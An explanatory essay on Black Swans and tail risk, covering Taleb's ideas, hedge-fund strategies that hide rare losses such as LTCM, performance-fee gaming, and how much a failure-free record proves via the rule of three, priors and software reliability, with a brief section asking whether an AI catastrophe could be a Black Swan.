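# Black Swans and Advanced AI: How Long Runs of Success Can Hide Rare Disasters

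## What is a Black Swan?

A Black Swan is a rare, unexpected event of extreme impact that people afterwards explain as if they could have seen it coming. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former Wall Street trader who writes about probability, gave the term this meaning. Long before him, the Roman poet Juvenal used the black swan as an emblem of rarity. Millions of sightings had made Europeans certain that all swans were white, but the first black swan that travellers found in Australia was enough to prove them wrong.

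Taleb (2007), in *The Black Swan*, lists three attributes of a Black Swan. The event is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And human nature leads people to make up explanations afterward that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the Internet and the stock market crash of October 1987. The third attribute explains why people stay exposed to such events. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, had already argued that tidy explanations keep people from learning properly from the past, because they forget how surprised they were.

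The idea matters for advanced AI because much of the evidence about AI systems is a record of past results, in tests and in everyday use. Drawing conclusions from such a record about events that have not yet happened is an old problem.

### The turkey and the butcher

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay written during the banking crisis, illustrates the problem with the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each feeding is more evidence that humans care about its welfare, so a turkey that kept statistics would grow more confident of this until day 1,001, when the butcher kills it.

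The turkey's confidence peaks on the evening before its death. Its data are accurate and its arithmetic may be perfect, but it does not know why the farmer feeds it, and another hundred days of feeding would not teach it. The feeding that reassures the turkey also fattens it for slaughter, so the danger grows along with the evidence of safety.

Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer, which Taleb (2020) treats as a central property of the concept in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. The turkey's slaughter is a Black Swan to the turkey but a White Swan to the butcher, who expects it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were likewise a Black Swan to the victims but not to the terrorists. In footnotes to a later edition of his prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb calls the search for an "objective" Black Swan, the same for all observers, the most severe mistake that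 readers make with his book.

*Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) proposes a test that estimates the largest event a given statistical pattern allows and counts a new event as a Black Swan if it exceeds that limit. Italian earthquakes are so densely recorded that a quake with only 1.23 times the energy of the largest one on record would count. No daily fall in the Dow Jones index would count, however large, because the record of daily moves is too thin. By this test the crash of 1987 is a "Grey Swan", whereas Taleb, who was trading in New York that day, says it was beyond anything one could have imagined the day before. The two verdicts are compatible because the test measures what the data allowed, while Taleb is describing what people believed at the time.

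### Induction, and what Taleb added

The turkey has reasoned by induction, from particular cases to a general rule. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, pointed out that induction assumes nature will keep behaving as it has, an assumption that people make out of habit and that reason cannot justify. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper tried to avoid this problem. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it, so Popper held that scientists should ask how any theory could be shown to be false.

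Taleb thinks that both ideas are much older than the people usually credited with them, and he claims neither. His own contribution is to ask about the consequences of the exception. When Sandis pressed him on this in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, an interview for *Philosophy Now*, he answered that people making decisions act on consequences and rarely on the likelihood of truth alone. Someone may refuse to eat a plant they are 99 percent sure is harmless, yet take a bet with a 0.1 percent chance of winning if the stake is small and the prize large. This is why his definition of a Black Swan includes extreme impact, whereas the discovery of black swans in Australia disproved a generalisation without harming anyone.

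Taleb also draws a practical conclusion that neither philosopher drew. If nobody can predict the outlier, trying to improve predictions is largely wasted effort, and people should instead ask how badly a wrong prediction would hurt them. His *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, which is on a US House of Representatives committee's website, applies this to banks. Because nobody can measure financial Black Swans in advance, the system has to be robust. A household can apply the same idea by keeping spare cash, which earns nothing but is available when a forecast fails.

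Sandis objected that a person who avoids the turkey's fate does so by learning from past shocks, which is also induction. Taleb replied that the two possible mistakes are not symmetrical, because a dangerous process can look tame for years, but once an extreme event has occurred, nobody can mistake the process for a tame one. This seems right, though it doesn't settle how much protection is justified against a shock that may never come.

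### Some terms from probability

A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes of something and the chance of each. A commuter roughly describes one when she says her drive takes half an hour on most days, longer when it rains, and, very rarely, three hours. The *tail* of the distribution is the part far from the ordinary outcomes, which in this example is the three-hour days.

*Expected value* is the average result over many repetitions. It is calculated by multiplying each outcome by its chance and adding up the products. A raffle ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000 has an expected value of 0.001 × $1,000, or $1. If the ticket costs $2, buyers lose an average of $1 per ticket in the long run, although each ticket either loses $2 or gains $998.

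A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average or the variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread. For example, if someone posts a hundred videos online, one of them may draw more views than the other ninety-nine together.

*Negative skew* is a pattern of many small gains and a few very large losses. A homeowner who never buys fire insurance saves the premium every year but may one year lose the house. A bet that nearly always pays $10 and occasionally costs $1,000 has the same pattern.

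Taleb divides the world into two regions by how much extreme observations matter. In *Mediocristan*, no single observation changes the total by much. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their combined weight. In *Extremistan*, one observation can outweigh all the rest combined. If 1,000 people have $100,000 each, they own $100 million in total, and adding one person with $100 billion multiplies that total roughly a thousandfold.

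Taleb also illustrates the difference with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to an improbable 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is $36 million, it is far more likely that one has almost all of it and the other has about $1,000 than that each has $18 million. Similarly, a year of terrible losses in Mediocristan comes from many ordinary misfortunes, while in Extremistan it usually comes from one event.

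Taleb argues that shocks in Extremistan are more consequential, not more frequent, although readers often assume they are constant. On most days, a fat-tailed process can be quieter than a thin-tailed one. He also distinguishes fat tails, which are a feature of the process, from Black Swans, which result from somebody's incomplete knowledge. A fat tail only makes a Black Swan's consequences worse. A statistician who uses the right distribution may therefore be broadly prepared for an event that astonishes a colleague who uses the wrong one. Taleb calls such an event a Grey Swan for the prepared statistician. When he does not know whether he is in Extremistan, he acts as if he is.

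Black Swans can also be welcome. A review of the book in Prospect gives the rise of Google as an example. Taleb argues that people in scientific research and venture capital typically have little to lose and a lot to gain from a rare event, so they should seek as many such chances as they can. He contrasts a biotech company, whose surprises are usually good, with a bank, whose surprises are almost all bad.

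### Other names for rare disasters

Many rare disasters were foreseeable, and several writers have coined terms to distinguish them from Black Swans. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, uses "perfect storm" to mean a rare conjunction of things that people already understand. An example would be a spring tide, a gale and a swollen river on the same night. An analyst can estimate how often each occurs and how often they coincide. A Black Swan comes from a gap in knowledge, so the analyst lacks comparable information for an estimate.

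Michele Wucker, a policy writer, described the opposite kind of event in *The Gray Rhino* (2016). A gray rhino is a large, probable danger in plain view that people fail to act on. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, stayed closest to Taleb. In *On the Meaning of a Black Swan in a Risk Context* (2013), he defined a Black Swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to present knowledge and beliefs. Anyone who uses the term this way must therefore say whose knowledge they mean, and at what date.

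The physicist Didier Sornette disputes the more basic claim that the largest events come without warning. *Prediction* (2010) sets out the view he opposes, that a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop growing, so nothing distinguishes it beforehand. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that many extreme events, which he calls dragon-kings, form a separate class with their own causes. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the pattern of other French cities would suggest, because centuries of centralised government fed its growth.

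Sornette's main case is the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls 10 percent in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three such falls in a row would be one in a billion, and investors would wait about 4 million years to see it. Yet crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades. The independence assumption fails because one large loss in a crash helps bring on the next. Sornette concludes that instability builds up in a market before a crash and leaves detectable traces.

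How well this works in practice is harder to judge. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls it a myth that Black Swans rule finance and cites warnings issued before the 2006 peak in US real estate and before corrections in Chinese stocks, but the claims of success come from the forecasters themselves. Sornette notes that his method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a crash or just a slow decline. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, concede that scarce data make the field delicate. Even if the forecasts always succeeded, Taleb's definition would still hold, because a crash that one research group foresaw is still a Black Swan to investors who never heard the forecast. But that success would weaken his advice to give up on prediction.

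Many writers use "Black Swan" much more loosely than Taleb does, for any rare, huge loss hidden by a run of good results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of AI, does so in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter treats Black Swans as an especially difficult version of the problem of fat tails, and one of its illustrations is a bet whose odds are fully known in advance. Both foreseeable and unforeseen losses matter for AI, since either can ruin people. From here on, "Black Swan" has Taleb's meaning, and "tail risk" means the risk of rare, extreme outcomes in general.

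### Can an AI catastrophe be a Black Swan?

At first sight, an AI disaster does not seem to be a Black Swan, because a Black Swan lies outside expectation and people have discussed AI disasters in books and at conferences for decades. For example, the 2008 book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter on biases also has a chapter by him on AI.

People's plans and precautions are a better measure of what they expect than their talk. Taleb argues that if anyone in charge had thought an attack like September 11 worth their attention, aircraft would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. For AI, the evidence includes what a developer's tests cover, which losses an insurer has priced, and what a government has ready for an emergency. An executive may have read every warning about AI and still run a company that can survive only if all of them are wrong. A catastrophe would then be a Black Swan to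 the company, judged by its plans, even though it would be a gray rhino or a perfect storm to the people who published the warnings.

A catastrophe could also surprise the people who warned of it. Taleb remarks that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude, and he still counts it as a Black Swan. An AI disaster might likewise be of a familiar kind but take a form or reach a scale that no one had described. Taleb told Sandis that he warns against focusing on a single possible rare event because the next large surprise will probably not resemble the one people have in mind.

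Hindsight would be unusually misleading after an AI disaster, because so many scenarios have already been published that one of them is likely to resemble whatever happens. Its author will then seem to have predicted the disaster. To tell foresight from luck, we would need to know how many other scenarios the same author had put forward, and how confident they were in each.

The definition of a Black Swan does not establish how probable an AI catastrophe is. We cannot infer that a disaster is likely because someone has imagined it, or unlikely because nobody has planned for it. Surprise also does not excuse the people who were surprised. Paté-Cornell complained that people use both terms, "Black Swan" and "perfect storm", as reasons to wait for an accident before acting on the risk. A developer that had specific warnings and left them out of its plans could truthfully call the resulting disaster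 a Black Swan, but it would still have to explain why it ignored them.

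## How can a losing bet look like a steady winner?

A run of good results can mislead even when the odds are fixed and anyone could work them out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a financial instrument with a 98 percent chance of earning $10 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1,000. A buyer would make money in about 98 of every 100 rounds but lose an average of $10.20 a round, since the expected value is $9.80 (0.98 × $10) minus $20 (0.02 × $1,000).

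If the rounds are independent, the chance of winning all n rounds is 0.98ⁿ. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 players.

| Rounds played | Chance of no loss | Perfect records among 1,000 players | Winnings of each perfect player | Average result of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 50% | 503 | $340 | −$346.80 |
| 50 | 36% | 364 | $500 | −$510 |
| 100 | 13% | 133 | $1,000 | −$1,020 |

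After 50 rounds, the 364 players with perfect records have won $182,000 between them. The other 636 have lost about $692,000, or nearly $1,100 each.

A lucky player can't see the danger in her own results. Every round paid her exactly $10, so her measured loss rate and volatility are both zero. Volatility, the usual measure of financial risk, is the standard deviation of returns, or roughly how far a typical result is from the average. The true standard deviation is about $141 a round. Taleb was describing this kind of gap when he wrote, in *On the Plumage of Birds*, that a portfolio manager asked to define "risk" will probably offer a measure that leaves out the Black Swan.

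Suppose an investor wants to hire one of the 1,000 players based on their records. The 364 with perfect records will look best, although everyone made the same bad bet. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2013), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, found that real investors' money flows quickly and strongly to recently successful hedge funds, which are lightly regulated private funds for institutions and wealthy people. If the 364 play another 50 rounds, about 133 of them will have 100 straight wins. By then they will probably be betting far more money, much of it other people's.

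How much of a track record is due to luck depends on how much results vary and how many people started. Jorion (2001), in a review of *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb's book about chance in markets, agrees with Taleb that luck plays a minor role in dentistry but can overwhelm skill in trading. Judging only by the winners can also mislead people about whole countries. Jorion and a colleague compared stock markets across the twentieth century and found that the United States had the highest return. People who say that stocks always rise over 20 years usually have that market in mind, but someone who bought Russian or Argentine shares in 1900 did much worse.

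### Selling insurance against rare events

The most common way to get this pattern of returns in real markets is to sell options. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell an asset, such as a basket of shares, at a fixed price until a fixed date. If that price is far below today's, the option is worth using only after a crash, so it works as insurance. The seller collects a small premium for each option and usually keeps it as profit. But after a crash, the seller has to buy the shares for much more than they are worth.

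Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, show how easily someone could build a business on this. Their invented manager, Oz, has a doctorate in physics, rich acquaintances and no investment record. He raises $100 million and looks for an event that the market gives a one in ten chance, such as a stock market crash or a severe hurricane in Florida. He sells 110 million options on it at 10 cents each, which brings in $11 million, and will owe $1 per option if the event happens. He puts $110 million into Treasury bills paying 4 percent, so he can pay the option holders in full if necessary.

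Nine times out of ten, he owes them nothing. The fund has then earned $11 million from the options and $4.4 million in interest, a return of 15.4 percent. Oz charges the standard hedge fund fee of 2 percent of the money each year plus 20 percent of any profit above a benchmark, here 4 percent. After spending $1 million on computers and a small staff, he keeps over $3 million. His chance of getting through five years without the event is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent.

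In the year the event happens, the option holders take $110 million and the investors have about $4 million left of their $100 million. The options add nothing on average, because Oz collects $11 million every year and pays out $110 million one year in ten. His investors therefore pay him more than $4 million in each good year for a strategy that earns, on average, about as much as Treasury bills.

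Many strategies work like this without anyone explicitly selling an option. Some funds buy shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover. They make a small profit if the deal goes through, as most do, and a large loss if it collapses. Foster and Young mention credit default swaps (contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay) and bets on the gaps between interest rates. They do not think most managers are as cynical as Oz. In a longer paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), they point out that a manager may honestly believe he has outsmarted the market, and that his investors end up in the same position either way.

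### Taleb's trader

Carlos, a character in *Fooled by Randomness*, trades emerging-market bonds. By Yudkowsky's account, his strategy made close to $80 million over six years without a bad quarter, then lost $300 million in one catastrophe. The book mixes real people with invented ones, so Carlos is better read as an illustration than as a documented case.

Carlos held bonds, whose risk resembled that of selling insurance. A risky government pays high interest because it may one day stop paying, so the lender collects a little extra each year until the default. According to The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 3*, a summary of the book on an investment blog, Carlos also bought more whenever prices dipped. This makes money as long as prices recover, and each recovery makes the next purchase feel safer. But it also means that a trader owns the most bonds when prices fall and don't recover.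 This happened to Carlos in the summer of 1998, when he was heavily invested in Russian bonds.

His $80 million over 24 quarters averages about $3.3 million a quarter. At that rate, he would have needed more than 22 years without a loss to earn back what he lost in one summer.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a real hedge fund whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in Economics, nearly collapsed the same summer. The official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

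Many of LTCM's trades were bets on spreads, the gaps in yield between similar investments. A bond that is slightly riskier or harder to sell than another pays a little more. A trader who thinks the gap is too wide buys the cheaper bond and sells the more expensive one short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. The profit on each trade is small and, in calm markets, fairly dependable. In a panic, everyone wants whatever is safest and easiest to sell, and the gaps widen. Jorion describes LTCM as, in effect, a seller of options, like Carlos.

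After fees, the fund returned about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996 and just under 20 percent in 1997. At the end of 1997, the managers gave $2.7 billion back to investors, which reduced the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but they apparently did not shrink its positions. By the end of August 1998, the fund had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. If it had kept the $2.7 billion, the ratio would have been about 17.

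On August 17, Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved into safer assets, and spreads widened almost everywhere. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month and had $2.3 billion left. Yudkowsky, drawing on Taleb, writes that the fund was losing $100 million a day, which is close to the official August average of about $86 million per trading day. He also writes that LTCM had borrowed $125 billion, but the official report lists that amount as its total assets.

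By late September, LTCM was days from default. On September 23, fourteen of the firms that had traded with the fund agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent ownership. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal but contributed no money. The firms had good reason to prevent a default, since LTCM estimated that one could cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion.

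LTCM's founders later called the market conditions of 1998 a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. If daily price changes followed a bell curve, nobody should expect to see such a day in the lifetime of the universe. Yudkowsky responds that the event was obviously not that improbable. It is much more likely that the model was wrong.

According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, spreads widened in many markets at once, and they widened further and for longer than calmer years had suggested they could. The model missed this. The fund reportedly had more than 60,000 trades across North America, Europe and Asia and looked well diversified, but a large share of those trades depended on spreads narrowing. The model also assumed that LTCM could sell when it needed to, but its positions were too big to sell quickly without worsening its losses. Before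 the crisis, LTCM had maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as investing in the S&P 500 index of large US companies without borrowing.

Because LTCM had borrowed so much, these mistakes nearly destroyed the fund. Between the start of the year and the end of August, it lost about $2.5 billion, or 2 percent of its $125 billion in assets. That would have been a disappointing year for an investor who held similar positions without borrowing, but it was more than half of LTCM's capital. Leverage also kept the fund from waiting for prices to recover, because its trading partners revalued its positions every day and demanded more collateral as their value fell. Even if every spread had narrowed again by Christmas, the fund might not have been able to make its payments at the end of September.

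The model and the leverage are hard to separate completely, since the managers used the model to decide how much leverage was safe. Still, I blame the leverage more, because a fund with the same faulty model and much less debt would probably have survived.

The fund's past returns had helped it borrow so much. Banks and other trading partners accepted balance sheets that revealed little about its risks, partly because of those returns and its founders' reputation.

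### Why pay rewards hidden losses

A hedge fund manager usually takes a share of the profits and gives nothing back after a loss. This makes a bet like Oz's attractive to the manager even when it is worthless to investors. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill has a calculable chance of matching any series of returns that a skilled manager produces, even without knowing how the skilled manager does it.

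The proof uses fair bets. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10 percent every year. To match one such year, an unskilled manager sells options so that his fund grows by 10 percent with a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, and otherwise loses everything. The bet is fair because he adds nothing on average (1.1 × 1/1.1 = 1). His chance of matching ten such years in a row is (1/1.1)^10, or about 39 percent. So investors who see ten excellent years may be looking at an unskilled manager who had a better than one in three chance of producing them. If the fee never falls below zero, he also expects to earn at least as much per dollar of expected return as the skilled manager does.

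The obvious reforms don't solve this. A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but an option seller's fund can keep reaching new peaks until the day it collapses. Delaying the bonus fails whenever the crash comes after the delay ends. Foster and Young find that making managers invest their own money is not enough either. The events of 1998 suggest one reason, which is that a personal stake discourages people who know they are gambling much more than people who trust their own record. LTCM's partners had large stakes in their fund and lost most of them, and Carlos, in Taleb's story, had his own money in Russian bonds.

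*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, a later paper from the same research, concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Even taking back past bonuses after a loss will not solve this problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

The *Sharpe ratio*, the most popular statistic for judging funds, makes the problem worse. It divides a fund's average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of its returns, so high, smooth profits score best. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) showed that a manager with no skill could get the highest possible score by selling insurance against extreme market moves in both directions, with more exposure to crashes than to surges. The fund then earns modest, regular profits and occasionally suffers a disaster.

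One example is Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed in 1998 to have the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to press reports, its manager promised profits of 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30 percent. Selling put options appears to explain much of the fund's performance. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

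Goetzmann and colleagues also tested the opposite case, an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will beat the others. Using US data from 1981 to 1999, they found that the analyst would have made money every year, typically about 64 percent. Yet even a fund that employed such an analyst in every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. Its profits were always large but varied from year to year, and that variation lowers the ratio. After 50 straight wins in Yudkowsky's bet, the standard deviation of a player's returns is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit.

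Other measures are harder to manipulate. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) describes one that scores each return by how much it would matter to a cautious investor, so one huge loss can outweigh many small gains. But it is calculated from past returns, so a fund that hasn't crashed yet can score very well.

### When a smooth record is deserved

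Good strategies also produce smooth records. Suppose the instrument in Yudkowsky's example paid $25 for each win instead of $10, with the same 2 percent chance of losing $1,000. Its expected value would be $24.50 minus $20, a gain of $4.50 a round. The chance of 50 straight wins would still be 36 percent. A list of wins and losses would look the same for both versions, so an investor would have to compare the payout with the size and chance of the loss to tell which was worth buying.

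Insurers make their living from the profitable version of this bet, collecting many small premiums and occasionally paying large claims. They do well if they have charged enough. This is why Jorion disagrees with Taleb, who advises buying options because he considers them generally too cheap. Jorion writes that much academic research has found options to be overpriced insurance, even over long periods. He adds that Warren Buffett, then the richest investor in the United States, sells insurance when the price is right. If Jorion is correct, many option sellers have earned their steady profits fairly, and an investor who avoided them all would give up good returns.

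A winning record is still some evidence that a bet is good. If the chance of the $1,000 loss were 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the original $10 bet would gain an average of $4.95 a round and have a 78 percent chance of winning 50 times in a row. Such a run is about twice as likely with the good bet as with the bad one. That is a reason to think slightly better of the player, but a weak one if bad bets are common.

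An investor can learn more by asking how the money was made. Oz's clients would have needed to know only that the fund would owe $110 million if a one-in-ten event occurred. Foster and Young propose requiring hedge funds to register, report their returns regularly and tell investors how much they could lose. Alternatively, a manager could guarantee a limit on losses, much as a carmaker offers a warranty. Skilled managers may resist disclosing how they invest, since competitors could copy them, but they also have the most to gain from proving that their returns don't come from hidden risks like Oz's.

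The worst case is easier to find in some strategies than in others. Oz's contracts fix the most he can owe. LTCM's greatest possible loss depended on how far spreads would widen and whether anyone would buy what it needed to sell, and its lenders could not have learned that from any contract. They could have tested its portfolio against imagined disasters, but as Jorion points out, people's ability to think of the worst limits such tests.

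## How much does a run without failure prove?

The 50 straight wins in Yudkowsky's bet were weak evidence, but a longer run would have been stronger evidence. If the risk of loss is 2 percent in each round, fewer than 5 players in 100 get through 150 rounds without a loss, so a player who wins 150 straight rounds has some reason to think the true risk is lower than 2 percent. Statisticians use the same reasoning to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a failure that has not yet happened.

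### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The ceiling is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

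The *rule of three* puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1 percent. The approximation is poor for very short runs (after 10 clean trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact figure is 26 percent) but good beyond about 30. A tester who wants 99 percent confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the rule in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples is a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make organs show up on a scan. The usual agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss this example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) and note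 that the rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8 percent. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. There is about a 78 percent chance that 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no serious reactions, so the result gives doctors little help in choosing between the two. They would need 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to bring the upper limit down to the old agent's risk.

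Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember the rule of three when a paper reports no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

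The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were at the ceiling or above, at most 5 testers in 100 would see such a clean run. This is different from a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the ceiling. Calculating that chance for this particular machine also requires knowing how plausible a high failure rate was before the test.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of a prior

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the next trial is to succeed after n successes in a row. His answer, the *rule of succession*, is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure. After 300 clean trials, that is 1 in 302, or about 0.33 percent. The rule of three gives a figure roughly three times as high because it sets an upper limit, while Laplace's rule gives a best estimate. For Taleb's turkey, after 1,000 feedings, Laplace's rule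 gives a 1,001/1,002 chance, or 99.9 percent, of being fed the next morning.

Laplace's answer depends on his assumption, before the first trial, that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a *prior*. Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each failure rate by the chance that this rate would have produced the record, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With Laplace's prior, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

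When a record contains no real failures, the imaginary failure is the only one in the calculation, so starting with a tenth of a failure instead of a whole one makes the estimated failure rate about ten times lower. If the record contained hundreds of real failures, one imaginary failure would make almost no difference.

Winkler and colleagues argue that Laplace's prior makes no sense for the contrast agent, since it gives even odds that the agent harms more than half the people who take it. They suggest using the old agent's risk, 0.15 percent, as the best guess for the new one, and assuming a 95 percent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without harm, the best guess falls to 0.022 percent and the upper limit to 0.11 percent, compared with an upper limit of 1.8 percent from the rule of three.

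That is a steep fall, considering that the old agent would usually have passed the same trial. The estimate falls so far because this prior carries only as much weight as 28 patients, and the trial added 167. A doctor who started with the same best guess, but held it as firmly as if it rested on 5,000 patients, would lower it only from 0.15 to 0.145 percent. The two doctors' estimates would then differ by a factor of more than six, and no one could tell from the 167 cases which of them is right.

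Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the ceiling as an estimate is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. The rule of three puts the ceiling on the test's false-positive rate at 3/13,000. If the true rate were that high, Casey's chance of being ill would be less than 2 percent, and if the test never gave false positives, she would certainly be ill. Her father and his colleagues chose a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test and estimated her chance of being ill at 5.3 percent. Compared with that estimate, using the ceiling would have understated her risk by almost two-thirds.

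### A sound system or a hidden fault

A simpler kind of prior has only two possibilities. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that a new system is sound and fails once in a million uses, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and fails once in a thousand. They use it 1,000 times without a failure.

A faulty system gets through 1,000 uses with probability 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A sound system does so 99.9 percent of the time. The probability of a fault is now

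(0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 0.999) ≈ 3.9 percent.

The table continues the calculation for longer runs.

| Clean uses so far | Probability of the fault | Expected failures in the next million uses | Share of those failures due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 101 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 40 | 98% |
| 3,000 | 0.55% | 6.5 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 0.075% | 1.7 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 1.0 | 0.5% |

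(The expected failures assume that nobody repairs the system during the next million uses.)

The first 1,000 uses, all without failure, cut the expected number of failures by more than half. But nearly all the remaining danger comes from the possibility the engineers now consider unlikely. Out of 100 companies in this position, about 96 own a sound system and can each expect one failure in the next million uses, while about four own an unsound one and can each expect a thousand. An engineer who treats the 96 percent chance of a sound system as a certainty would therefore ignore about 98 percent of the expected failures.

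After 10,000 clean uses, the probability that the fault exists is only about one in 200,000. This seems much stronger than the rule of three, which still allows a failure rate of 300 in a million after the same run. The difference comes entirely from assuming that only two failure rates are possible. If the hidden fault caused one failure in 100,000 uses instead of one in 1,000, its probability would fall only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent, and it would still account for half of the expected failures. A clean run is strong evidence against faults that would have shown up several times in that many uses, but it is almost no evidence against much rarer ones, and it can't exclude a fault that the engineers left off their list.

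### Software that must almost never fail

For some software, even very rare failures are unacceptable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how anyone could know that such software is good enough. It cites a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

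By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single unit, or about 340 years for 1,000 units running side by side. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy of such a system fail, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once, though the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.

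Even combined with a prior, a short run without failure is weak evidence that a program will last much longer. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts from a form of complete ignorance and sees a program run for some period without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without failure, that observer should give it about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. They also worked out what someone would have to believe before the test to conclude, after the same 1,000 hours, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million more. In their examples, that person already had to put the chance between 46 and 50 percent, so the test would have added almost nothing.

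Fixing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

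Engineers can often make reliable hardware out of unreliable parts by installing three of each and using the majority output. If each part fails once in a million operations and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion operations. Some developers hoped to do the same with software by having separate teams write the same program, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce.

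A long test without failures can hide this dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably pass without a joint failure. The testers might take that as proof that the versions were independent, and would then think joint failures 1,000 times rarer than they are.

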